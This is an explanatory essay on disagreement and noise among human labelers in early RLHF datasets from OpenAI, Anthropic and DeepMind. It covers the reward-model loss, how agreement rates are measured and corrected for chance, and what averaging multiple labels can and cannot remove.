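# Labeler disagreement and noise in early human-feedback datasets

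## How human comparisons became training data, and what an agreement rate measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits tasks such as summarizing, where most people can tell a good result from a bad one but no formula can score results reliably. Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind used the method on language models, which until then had mainly learned to predict the next word of a text. The companies paid people, called labelers, to read two or more outputs for the same prompt and choose the best one.

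Labelers typically disagreed on about a quarter of these comparisons or more. One explanation is that single labels were noisy, in which case each comparison had a right answer that the companies could have found by buying more labels. The other is that the training target was ill defined, so labelers who were all asked which output was better were in effect answering different questions. Which explanation is right matters a good deal for what the trained models learned, but neither the training method nor the usual measure of agreement is enough to determine this alone.

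### From comparisons to a trained model

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip in each pair. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used three steps to train models to summarize Reddit posts.

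1. People compare outputs. A labeler reads a post and two summaries of it, and marks on a nine-point scale which summary is better and how confidently. The public dataset holds 64,832 comparisons of this kind. Most comparisons went to a single labeler, because the researchers wanted as many comparisons as possible for the hours they paid for.
2. A reward model learns to predict the choices. This is a language model with an extra final layer that produces a single number, a score, for any post and summary. Once trained, it can score summaries that no person has read.
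3. A language model trains against the score. It writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The researchers subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from where it started, since the reward model's scores are only worth much for texts like the ones it learned from.

The researchers can then collect comparisons of the new model's outputs and repeat the process. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same approach to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. Their labelers ranked four to nine outputs at a time, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. This is an efficient way to collect comparisons, but it also means that one person's idea of a good answer enters the data up to 36 times for a single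 prompt.

In all these projects, the comparisons influence the final model through a single score that the reward model assigns to each output. Any disagreement among the labelers has to be reduced to that score.

### What the reward model makes of a split vote

The reward model learns by minimizing a loss, a quantity that measures how badly its scores fit the labels. For one comparison, the loss that Stiennon and colleagues used is

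loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores the labeler's choice 2 points above the other summary. Then σ(2) is about 0.88, which means that the model gave this choice an 88% chance, and the loss is a mere 0.13. Had the labeler chosen the other summary, the loss would have been 2.13. Equal scores cost 0.69 whichever way the labeler goes. Training adjusts the scores to bring the total down over the whole dataset. (With four options, as in the work of Ziegler and colleagues, the model assigns each option a probability from its score, and the loss is minus the log of the probability of the one chosen.)

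The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired contests. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Similarly, the gap between two outputs' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. The analogy is limited because the result of a comparison depends on who is judging, unlike the result of a chess game, which both players accept.

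Suppose 100 labelers judge the same pair and 60 choose the first output. The total loss is lowest when σ of the gap equals 0.60, which happens at a gap of log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. With 90 votes for the first output the gap would be 2.20, and with 50 it would be zero. A split vote therefore has the same effect on the scores as a small difference in quality. In practice, training data seldom includes many votes on one pair, but the reward model gives similar scores to similar outputs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs also pull the gap towards zero.

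This reading is correct if the labelers share a standard and the two outputs are close. It is a poor one if 60 labelers firmly prefer the first output and 40 just as firmly prefer the second. Both populations produce the same votes, and therefore the same loss and scores. The formula has no term for who did the judging, so it cannot separately represent labelers who want different things.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context: anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. They give the example of an imaginary chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users prefer not to see the information and the rest want it,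 minimizing the loss gives a score gap of log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4, against mentioning the grant. The gap would be the same whether the other 20% found the information mildly useful or could not afford college without it. More generally, training on comparisons from many people amounts to an implicit election. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the learned scores rank outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that here means each output's average share of the vote against the alternatives.

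The 2017 version, by contrast, did include a separate term for random mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, and a mistaken label against a clear winner does little to shrink the estimated gap between the two options. The loss formulas in the two later OpenAI papers, on summaries and on InstructGPT, do not include this term.

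The 2017 experiments also let people mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. Ties counted as half a vote for each clip, and pairs marked impossible to compare were dropped from the data. The reward model was therefore trained toward a gap of zero between the clips' predicted rewards both when one person judged them equal and when two people chose opposite clips.

### Agreement rates and chance

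The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same output. Most comparisons had only one labeler, so the projects measured agreement on a subset that more than one person labeled. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five labelers each, and Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool.

The meaning of an agreement rate depends on which two people are compared. Agreement between two labelers measures how much a label depends on who gave it. Agreement between a labeler and a researcher measures whether labelers apply the standard the project intended. When two researchers disagree, the people who set the standard differ on how to apply it, so the disagreement is harder to attribute to carelessness by contractors.

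The agreement rate also depends on the number of options. Two people who choose at random agree on half of all comparisons when there are two options and on a quarter when there are four. So the roughly 60% agreement that Ziegler and colleagues reached among themselves on four-way choices cannot be compared directly with the 73% that Stiennon and colleagues reached among themselves on two-way choices. Two people who both recognize the best output on the same 46% of comparisons and guess on the rest would agree 73% of the time with two options (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.50) and just under 60% of the time with four (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.25).

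A standard correction takes out the part of the agreement that guessing would produce. For an agreement rate a and k options, it is

corrected agreement = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The result is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. It is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 47%, for the four-way choices and (0.73 − 0.50)/0.50, or 46%, for the two-way choices. The raw difference of 13 points shrinks to less than one point.

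Three problems make the match less reliable. First, the correction assumes that a person who guesses is equally likely to pick any option. If two of four summaries are plainly bad, people will guess between the other two and agree more often than one time in four. Second, the correction widens the margins of error. Stiennon and colleagues give their 73% with a margin of 4 points, which becomes 8 after correction. Third, the two projects compared outputs of different models. Even so, the rise from 60% to 73% is not evidence that researchers had come to agree more about what a good summary is.

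When measuring agreement, Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison on which either person expressed indifference. This tends to raise the agreement rate, because two people would be most likely to disagree on pairs that one of them considers equal.

Even a clean agreement rate does not show how disagreement is spread across comparisons. A comparison's vote share, p, is the fraction of the whole labeler population that would choose the first output, and two labelers drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A rate of 73% could come from a vote of about 84 to 16 on every comparison, in which case each has a clear favorite and a single label goes against it about one time in six. The same rate could also come from unanimous votes on 46% of comparisons and even votes on the other 54%, in which case more than half the dataset has no favorite. Many mixtures of these two cases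 would also give 73%.

### Four causes of disagreement

A short example from Stiennon and colleagues' data shows the main reasons two labelers might choose differently. A 20-year-old man writes on Reddit that he has his first date tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. They will cycle to the beach. He is nervous and excited, and he wants tips on what to bring and do. One model's summary, here called the plain summary, mentions the girl he just met, the beach and his questions. Another model's summary, here called the nervous summary, mentions that this is his first date, the cycling, his request for tips and his nerves. Suppose a group of labelers has to choose between them.

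A **random error** is a slip that is independent of other labelers' slips on the same pair. For example, a labeler may prefer the nervous summary but click the wrong button, or read too fast to notice that the plain one omits the first date. If labelers are right more often than wrong, taking the majority of enough labels removes these errors.

In a close call, the labelers all agree that a summary should carry the essence of the post, and they find that the two summaries do so about equally well. One says how the couple met, and the other mentions that it is his first date. Because the labelers have to pick one, the vote splits nearly in half. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the vote share, but the share stays near half. Not much is at stake, since a model that learns to write either summary has done about as well as it could.

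Labelers have a **real difference** when they judge summaries by different standards. Some think the nerves are the point of the post, because a man who is anxious about tomorrow is asking for reassurance as much as for a packing list. Others think a summary should state the situation and the question and leave feelings out. Neither group has made a mistake, and both would give the same answers if the researchers asked them again next week. The instructions did not rule out either view. They listed six qualities in descending order of weight, from essence to style, and stated that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one against another. Averaging the answers records the larger group's standard as the label but does not remove the difference, which is as wide among a thousand labelers as among ten.

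Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the method does not specify whose preferences a model should follow. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and do not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

A **shared error** is a departure from the intended standard that many labelers make in the same direction. If the nervous summary were changed to put the date on the wrong day, the researchers would reject it, because they want accurate summaries. But labelers in a hurry may look for phrases they remember from the post, see "nervous and excited", and choose it anyway. Averaging the labels doesn't remove a shared error, and a large majority for the wrong choice makes it look better supported than it is. Shared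 errors can even raise the agreement rate between labelers, since people who take the same shortcut tend to give the same answer. To detect a shared error, someone who applies the intended standard has to check the labels.

That last definition depends on there being an intended standard. Stiennon and colleagues used their own. They wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired labelers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. A labeler who departed from the researchers' shared view had made an error in this sense. But when the researchers disagreed with one another, it is hard to say whether the labeler was mistaken or had sided with one researcher against another.

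Averaging therefore reliably removes only the first of these causes. Ziegler and colleagues put the word "noise" in quotation marks and warned that averaging more labels would not resolve all the practical difficulties of an ambiguous task. Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had co-written the earlier paper, were more hopeful about averaging. They thought much of the noise came from comparisons being difficult and subjective, but also that the disagreement between labelers suggested combining several labels per comparison could make the data more reliable.

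## What the projects reported, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic published overall agreement rates for five projects from this period, ranging from about 63% to nearly 80%. The spread could partly reflect differences in how careful the labelers were, but the projects also compared different people on different material, and some did much more than others to get labelers to agree before measuring agreement. How each project recruited and trained its labelers therefore matters about as much as its agreement rate.

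### Labelers trained to match the researchers

Stiennon and colleagues planned their labeling to avoid a problem from the 2019 project, whose labelers had liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Before hiring many people, they made a large number of comparisons themselves, had a few labelers do the same, and discussed the disagreements. They then drafted the instructions. They recruited labelers through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing.

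New labelers first did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, the researchers immediately told them which summary they had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. In the regular work, a labeler read each summary before seeing the post and wrote down what the summary seemed to mean. This helped catch ambiguous summaries, since someone who has already read the post can easily miss the ambiguity.

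The researchers kept checking labelers' work after training. They used answers to the shared pool of questions as a rough measure of each labeler's quality, and showed labelers the cases where they had disagreed with others. The researchers also occasionally did the task themselves to see how well each labeler matched them. Labelers could raise hard cases in a chat room, during office hours or occasionally on a video call. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers and kept the good ones for the whole project. To check whether labelers' standards were drifting, they included the same kind of comparison, an early model's summaries against human-written ones, in most batches. The share of comparisons that each side won stayed about constant.

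These rates therefore describe labelers whom the researchers had selected for agreement, coached toward it, and in some cases dismissed for lack of it. People given the same instructions without that selection and coaching would probably agree less.

The main result comes from comparisons between two summaries by the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, which had been trained on human-written summaries but not yet on human feedback. The researchers used this subset because they had labeled more of it than of any other. On it, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points).

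Labelers agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with one another, which looks odd but may be partly chance. The margins are one standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, and the 4-point gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points if the two rates are independent. In their introduction, Stiennon and colleagues call the labelers' rate "nearly as high as" the researchers' rate, although it is the higher of the two, and the data are consistent with either description.

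It may also be true that labelers agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other. This can happen if a labeler learns the researchers' standard and applies it consistently. For example, if the researchers split about 84 to 16 on every pair, they would agree with each other 73% of the time, as reported, but a labeler who always chose the majority's preference would agree with a randomly drawn researcher 84% of the time.

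Labelers agreed with researchers on an estimated 73% of the training data, give or take 3 points, averaged over all labelers and weighted by how much each contributed. This figure is more relevant than the 77% to what the reward model learned from. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons they shared. In the final evaluations, which compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, both rates were 73%. Agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

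Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, extended the method to whole novels and kept many of the same labelers. Their model summarizes short passages, then summarizes groups of those summaries, and repeats this until one summary covers the book. Labelers who compared two outputs judged them only against the text the model was summarizing at that step, so they did not need to know the book. Quality control was similar, but a second labeler also often reviewed the first one's work in detail, and the first could reply.

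Their agreement rate of "nearly 80%" comes from the final evaluation, not those training comparisons, and measures how often two labelers agreed on the relative quality of the models' summaries. For this evaluation, the researchers chose 40 of the most popular books of 2020 and had two labelers read each one, which took each labeler more than 12 hours on average. Both labelers then wrote their own summary and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Few other labelers in this period are likely to have known their material so well. The summaries also came from models of two sizes and three kinds of training, so many pairs probably differed clearly in quality.

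Wu and colleagues noticed that, during training, labelers agreed less when they considered the source text less coherent. This happened more at the higher levels, where the source text was a string of model-written summaries. The same labelers became less consistent because the material got worse.

### Screening for InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues needed people to judge responses to almost anything customers typed into a language model, a much broader task than judging summaries of Reddit posts. Of the prompts, 46% asked the model to generate text such as a story, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas, and only 4% asked for a summary. Because some prompts touched on sensitive subjects, the researchers used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI.

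The test had four parts. Candidates flagged prompts and outputs that could provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several outputs for the same prompt. The researchers compared both the flags and the rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the first two parts and a grade of 6 on the third, but treated these as soft cutoffs and used their judgment to make the final choice.

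The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (± 1.5 points). Ouyang and colleagues considered this quite high for such a complex task and compared it with the 73% agreement among researchers in the summarization project. A reader could easily conclude from this comparison that the contractors were as consistent as experts.

That conclusion is stronger than the two numbers support. The 73% comes from different people doing a different task, so it doesn't measure how often OpenAI's researchers would have agreed on InstructGPT's prompts. The margins also aren't directly comparable, because the InstructGPT paper gives 95% intervals, about two standard errors in each direction, while the summarization paper gives one standard error. As a 95% interval, the researchers' rate could lie between about 65% and 81%, a range so wide that almost any plausible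 result for the contractors would have looked similar.

The researchers told labelers to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, which probably raised the 72.6% agreement rate by removing some of the cases most likely to divide them. But the labelers had not written the prompts and could only guess what the customer wanted, which probably lowered it. The standard also changed during the project. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeler who followed the instructions at both stages could therefore rank the same two outputs in opposite orders.

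Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers from the same companies, without giving them the screening test, to judge the finished models. These labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, somewhat more often than the screened group, so it is unclear whether the screening raised agreement.

### Breaking the judgment into parts

Another way to reduce disagreement is to give labelers a more definite question. *WebGPT* (Nakano and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI model that searches the web and writes answers with references. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset of questions from Reddit users who wanted simple explanations. An answer could run to several paragraphs on a subject the labeler knew nothing about, and the researchers wanted the comparisons to be as unambiguous as possible.

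Labelers were asked to rate how trustworthy each answer's references were, then mark how well each claim was supported, and then mark how relevant each claim was to the question. After doing this for both answers, they compared the two on several specific points before deciding which was more useful overall. The instructions ranked the criteria for this last decision, with unsupported information at the top. A comparison took about 10 minutes on average.

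Labelers were asked to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim, because the researchers thought that determining whether it was true would be difficult and subjective. This part of the design avoids a likely source of disagreement, but two labelers can still agree in accepting a false claim from a source that looks respectable.

The researchers recruited 10 contractors from Upwork and 46 from a labeling company, Surge AI. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. Each completed a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. The researchers completed about 100 comparisons and gave the same ones to every labeler. Labelers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73%.

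A more elaborate procedure produced about the same agreement as in the summarization project. The procedure may have had little effect, or it may have offset the difficulty of a harder task. No labelers compared the same answers using a simpler procedure, so we can't tell which. For most of the project, labelers had to complete all the steps only 10% of the time, and otherwise could skip everything except the final verdict. The reward model was trained only on the final verdict.

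The five most active contractors supplied about half of the data, including the demonstrations of how to answer a question. If the 73% is an average that weights each labeler equally, it mostly describes people who contributed little.

DeepMind went further in the same direction with Sparrow, a dialogue model that also backs its factual claims with search results. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) divided good behavior into 23 short rules, such as rules against making threats or offering financial advice. In one task, labelers read an unfinished dialogue and chose the best of several continuations. In another, they tried to get the model to break a single rule, then reported whether they had succeeded. The aim was to replace a broad question about harm with a narrow one about a specific rule. Labelers took an interactive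 tutorial first, and the researchers used comprehension checks to improve the data.

Even so, labelers did not always agree on whether Sparrow had broken a rule. Glaese and colleagues suggest that labelers often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether the evidence supported a statement, and that some of the requirements were ambiguous or incomplete. Solving these problems would take better-informed labelers and better rules, rather than more careful labelers.

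Glaese and colleagues nevertheless believe that higher preference rates and fewer reported violations reflect real improvements in the model. This is reasonable as long as labelers' disagreements don't depend on which model wrote the response, because such disagreements make the difference between two models harder to see but don't reverse it.

An agreement rate that would be excellent for choices between two summaries could mean very little for judgments about whether a rule was broken. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in about 8% of conversations. Two labelers who each reported a violation in a random 8% of conversations, without reading them, would agree 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²), because they would usually both report nothing.

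### Leaving the standard to the labelers

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach to OpenAI's. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) deliberately left it mostly to labelers to decide what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. Labelers talked with a model that gave two possible responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for assistance and chose the better response, producing about 118,000 comparisons. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response, producing about 44,000.

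Most of the data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, where the researchers invited US-based workers who held the platform's "master" qualification. They reviewed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data by then, rather than testing everyone, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They vetted a further group from Upwork in a similar way, and did not select anyone in either group based on agreement. They expected people who write well and ask interesting questions to also be good judges of the answers, and reading a few conversations was easier than checking labels.

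Bai and colleagues measured agreement only afterwards. On about 320 examples, researchers and labelers made the same choice about 63% of the time, which the team calls poor and which is well below what OpenAI reported. Correcting for chance reduces 63% to 26%, compared with 46% for a rate of 73%. Sampling error in a sample this size could account for about 5 points in either direction, which is not enough to explain the full difference from OpenAI's results.

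It is tempting to attribute the gap to the lighter screening, and this is probably part of the explanation. But there are other candidates:

- The researchers had not taught the labelers a standard, so the 63% partly measures whether two groups of people happened to mean the same thing by "helpful" and "harmful".
- The labeler had written the request and knew what it was for. A researcher who judged the same two responses later presumably had only the text of the conversation.
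- Both responses often came from the same model, or from two versions of it, and may have been close in quality. Stiennon and colleagues' least proficient labelers did little better, about 65%, on pairs of this kind.
- The 320 examples may have been harder than average. Bai and colleagues suspected as much, because their reward model predicted the labelers' choices several points less accurately on these examples than on the full test set.

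Labelers indicated how strongly they preferred a response, and the researchers left out every comparison with the weakest level of preference before drawing the test examples. Excluding the cases that labelers found closest should have raised the rate, but it was still about 63%.

Bai and colleagues did not regard low agreement as a fatal problem. They hoped that a large, varied dataset and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good a use of money as a smaller dataset with closer checks. That hope is reasonable if the labelers' errors were mostly random and less so if many were shared, and the 63% agreement rate is consistent with either case.

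### The rates side by side

All the rates in the table are for choices between two outputs, or for rankings and ratings that imply such choices, so the chance rate is about 50%.

| Project and material | People compared | Agreement | What makes it hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, pairs of summaries from one model | Labeler and researcher | 77 ± 2% | Covers only the subset with the most researcher labels; omits indifferent answers |
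| Same pairs | Two researchers | 73 ± 4% | Wide margin (one standard error) |
| Same project, training data | Labeler and researcher | 73 ± 3% | Mixes easy and hard pairs; gives more weight to busier labelers |
| Same project, training data | Two labelers | 72% | Covers only comparisons that several labelers shared |
| Same project, final evaluations | Labeler and researcher | 73 ± 3% | Sets model summaries against human-written ones |
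| Same project, final evaluations | Two labelers | 73 ± 2% | Sets model summaries against human-written ones |
| Wu and colleagues, summaries of whole books | Two labelers | Nearly 80% | Both had read the book; the models differed widely; not the training data |
| *WebGPT*, answers with references | Labeler and researcher | 74% | Counts some neutral answers as half an agreement |
| Same project | Two labelers | 73% | Same treatment of neutral answers; a few people supplied most of the data |
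| Ouyang and colleagues, responses to customers' prompts | Two labelers | 72.6 ± 1.5% | Many kinds of task; rankings of 4 to 9 outputs; margin is a 95% interval |
| Bai and colleagues, turns in a conversation | Labeler and researcher | About 63% | About 320 examples, perhaps unusually hard; no shared standard |

The many agreement rates near 73% match partly by accident, since the projects calculated them differently. The treatment of neutral answers alone can move a rate by several points. Suppose two labelers judge the same 100 comparisons. They choose the same output on 60 and opposite outputs on 20, and on the last 20 one labeler chooses an output while the other calls the two equal. Stiennon and colleagues would drop the last 20 and report 60 out of 80, or 75%. *WebGPT* would count each of the 20 as half an agreement and report 70 out of 100, or 70%. If both labelers call the outputs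 equal, *WebGPT* presumably counts a full agreement, which raises the rate. So the 73% in one paper and the 73% in the other probably do not reflect the same level of agreement.

The choice of pairs matters even more. Within the summarization project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% to about 85%, depending on the labeler and on which outputs were compared, which is a wider range than the one across the five projects. A project that mostly compares a good model with a bad one will report high agreement, and that rate will fall as the two models become closer in quality, even if the labelers are just as careful.

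## Random error, and what averaging more labels would have removed

The simplest explanation of the disagreement is random error. Labelers sometimes chose the worse output because they were tired or rushed, or because they misread the text. Some published evidence fits this explanation fairly well.

### How many slips the agreement rates imply

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. They did not measure this figure, though early experiments suggested that the adjustment helped. Slips were likely because the contractors worked from a description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of clips.

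Because Atari games have a score, the researchers in the 2017 experiments could replace the contractors with a program that always chose the higher-scoring clip, and see how much worse people did. The later language projects had no such score. On most of the seven games, the contractors' labels worked about as well as the same number of labels from the program, or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer of the program's labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to human error, inconsistency between contractors, or an uneven pace of labeling that bunched the labels in a narrow range of situations. If error was the reason, more labels would largely have made up for it, since five human labels were often about as useful as three from the program.

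Some labels that differed from the game's score were not slips. In Enduro, a driving game, contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, even before it earned points. This helped the system learn the game, which was otherwise hard for it to learn. Someone who checked those labels against the score would have counted many as mistakes.

Nobody can write such a program for summaries, so the error rate has to be inferred from the agreement rate. The simplest model assumes that each labeler picks the better output independently and with the same probability p on every comparison. Two labelers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the same as if every comparison had a vote share of p. Setting this equal to 72%, the agreement between labelers on the summarization project's training data, gives a p of about 0.83. An error rate of only about 17% is therefore enough to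 produce 28% disagreement, because two labelers disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

A majority of three labels is right when all three labelers are right or exactly two are:

probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p at 0.83, a majority of three labels would be right about 92% of the time, and a majority of five about 96%. If the model is correct, collecting three labels per comparison would have more than halved the number of wrong labels in the dataset.

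An error rate of 17% is still high. A guess is right half the time, so a labeler would have to guess on about a third of all comparisons to be wrong on 17% of them. Christiano and colleagues assumed guessing on 10% of comparisons, which would produce an error rate of only 5%, and two such labelers would agree about 90% of the time. It is hard to believe that trained labelers, who earned an hourly wage and wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, were three times as careless as contractors who spent a few seconds on each pair.

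The 10% covers slips that people make even when the right choice is obvious, while the 17% has to cover everything, including pairs that were hard to tell apart. Pure carelessness therefore probably accounts for well under half of the disagreement, and anyone who attributes the disagreement to noise has to argue that people also erred at random on the hard pairs.

### The published test of averaging

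Stiennon and colleagues tested averaging on the part of the training data where enough labelers had judged the same comparisons. They compared the majority choice of three labelers with the researchers' choice. Agreement with the researchers rose from 72% for single labels to 77% for majorities. Stiennon and colleagues do not give a margin of error for this gain or the number of comparisons behind it.

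The independent-error model's prediction depends on how often the researchers were right. The simplest assumption is that a researcher, like a labeler, is right 83% of the time. This is reasonable because single labels agreed with researchers 72% of the time, the same rate at which labelers agreed with each other. The majority label and the researcher should then agree with probability 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17, or about 78%, which is within a point of the observed rate. The prediction is well below 92% because the researcher also makes mistakes, and even perfect labels would agree with such a researcher only 83% of the time.

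At the opposite extreme, labelers would be equally likely to choose either option on 56% of the comparisons and unanimous on the rest. Two labelers would again agree 72% of the time, but on the evenly split comparisons a majority vote of three would be as random as a single vote, so averaging would leave agreement with researchers at 72%.

Mixtures of the two give results in between. In every row of this table, two labelers agree about 72% of the time. The predictions follow from the model by simple arithmetic and do not come from Stiennon and colleagues.

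| Comparisons that are coin tosses | Error rate on the rest | Predicted agreement between a majority of three and a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 78% |
| 20% | 13% | 77% |
| 31% | 10% | 76% |
| 40% | 7% | 75% |
| 56% | None | 72% |

The reported 77% rules out the last row, unless the gain was due to chance in a small sample, but it does little to distinguish between the others. A dataset in which a fifth of the comparisons were coin tosses fits slightly better than one with none, and one with 31% fits about as well. Even one with 40% misses by only 2 points, and most of the agreement rates in the project have standard errors of 2 to 4 points.

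No version of this test could have been much sharper. For a single comparison, let c be the agreement rate after the correction for chance. Moving from one label to a majority of three raises the agreement with another person by

gain = c(1 − c) / 4

The gain is zero for an even split (c = 0) and for a unanimous vote (c = 1), and it peaks at 6.25 points when c is one half, a vote of about 85 to 15. Stiennon and colleagues found a gain of 5 points, close to that maximum, so a good share of the comparisons had lopsided votes that were short of unanimous.

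The gain from averaging is evidence that labelers were not choosing at random, but it does not show whether the outvoted labelers made mistakes or had different preferences. In the model, the "right" output is only the one that most people would choose. Suppose that on every comparison 17% of people sincerely preferred the other summary because they had a different idea of what a summary is for. A majority of three would agree with a researcher 78% of the time, the same rate as if 17% had misread the post. Averaging also would not have corrected any error that most of the labelers shared.

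### Why the project still bought one label at a time

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison, even though a majority of three is much more reliable. Under the independent-error model, they were right to label more comparisons instead. A fixed budget pays for either one label on each of 60,000 comparisons or three labels on each of 20,000, and the second and third labels on a comparison mostly repeat the information in the first.

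In information theory, one bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A label that is right 83% of the time carries about 0.35 bits about which output is better. The majority of three such labels carries about 0.61 bits, or 0.20 per label. Labeling three different comparisons once each therefore gives about 70% more information for the same money than taking the majority of three labels on one comparison.

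The reward model can use that information because it combines evidence from similar comparisons. If one labeler wrongly prefers a summary that omits the main question of a post, labels on many other posts will still teach the reward model that such omissions are bad. Training on many single labels therefore averages out independent errors much as a vote does. The researchers found that doubling the amount of data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, cutting the number of comparisons to a third would have lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points. They did not train a reward model on majority labels, so we don't know whether cleaner labels would have made up for that loss.

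One label per comparison cannot show whether labelers would have split evenly or clearly favored one option. This limitation matters less for training than for understanding the data. By collecting more comparisons instead of more labels for each, the project gave up most of the evidence that would show how much of its labelers' disagreement was noise.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried to improve the data by leaving out the labels they trusted least. For each labeler, they estimated the level of stated confidence above which the labeler's choices would match the researchers' own 80% of the time on average. Labels below this level improved the reward model less than labels above it, but including them still made the model more accurate. Leaving out the labelers with poorer agreement did not help either.

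These results count against one version of the noise explanation, in which a few careless people or a batch of guesses spoiled an otherwise clean dataset. However, the project had already dismissed its weakest labelers, so there may have been few such people left to remove. The results are compatible with errors spread thinly over everyone's work, because a label that is right only two times in three still moves the scores in the right direction on average, and discarding it does more harm than good. The results are equally compatible with close calls, where conflicting, low-confidence labels correctly pull the two scores together.

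### Finding wrong labels in Anthropic's data

Anthropic's comparisons are a more promising place to look for errors, since its labelers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. If errors are independent and researchers err as often as labelers, this implies that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. Anthropic published the data, and other researchers have since tried to find the wrong labels automatically. The public dataset contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. It doesn't include a second labeler's judgment, so every cleaning method needs some other standard for deciding which labels are wrong.

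Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared human preference labels with scores from eight reward models near the top of a public leaderboard. All eight models scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one on 7% of the comparisons, and five to seven did on another 19%. All eight scored the chosen response higher on 37%. The models matched labels about helpfulness much more consistently than labels about harm, where all eight matched the label only 22% of the time.

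Yeh and colleagues' study is the most informative of these because they also checked a sample by hand. They sorted the comparisons into four groups by the number of models that supported the label, drew 40 from each group, and had three people judge each comparison. The judges could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices. Where all eight models and most of the judges rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases to mislabeling and the rest to matters of taste, differing criteria, or pairs in which both responses were bad. Among comparisons on which the three judges could not agree, they attributed only 2% to mislabeling.

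These numbers imply fewer clear mistakes than one might expect from the 63% agreement rate. If 64% of the labels that all eight models rejected were mistakes, those mistakes would make up about 4.5% of the dataset. The true share in this group is probably a little lower, because the judges did not overturn every label in it, but the other groups may also contain mistakes. The sample is also small.

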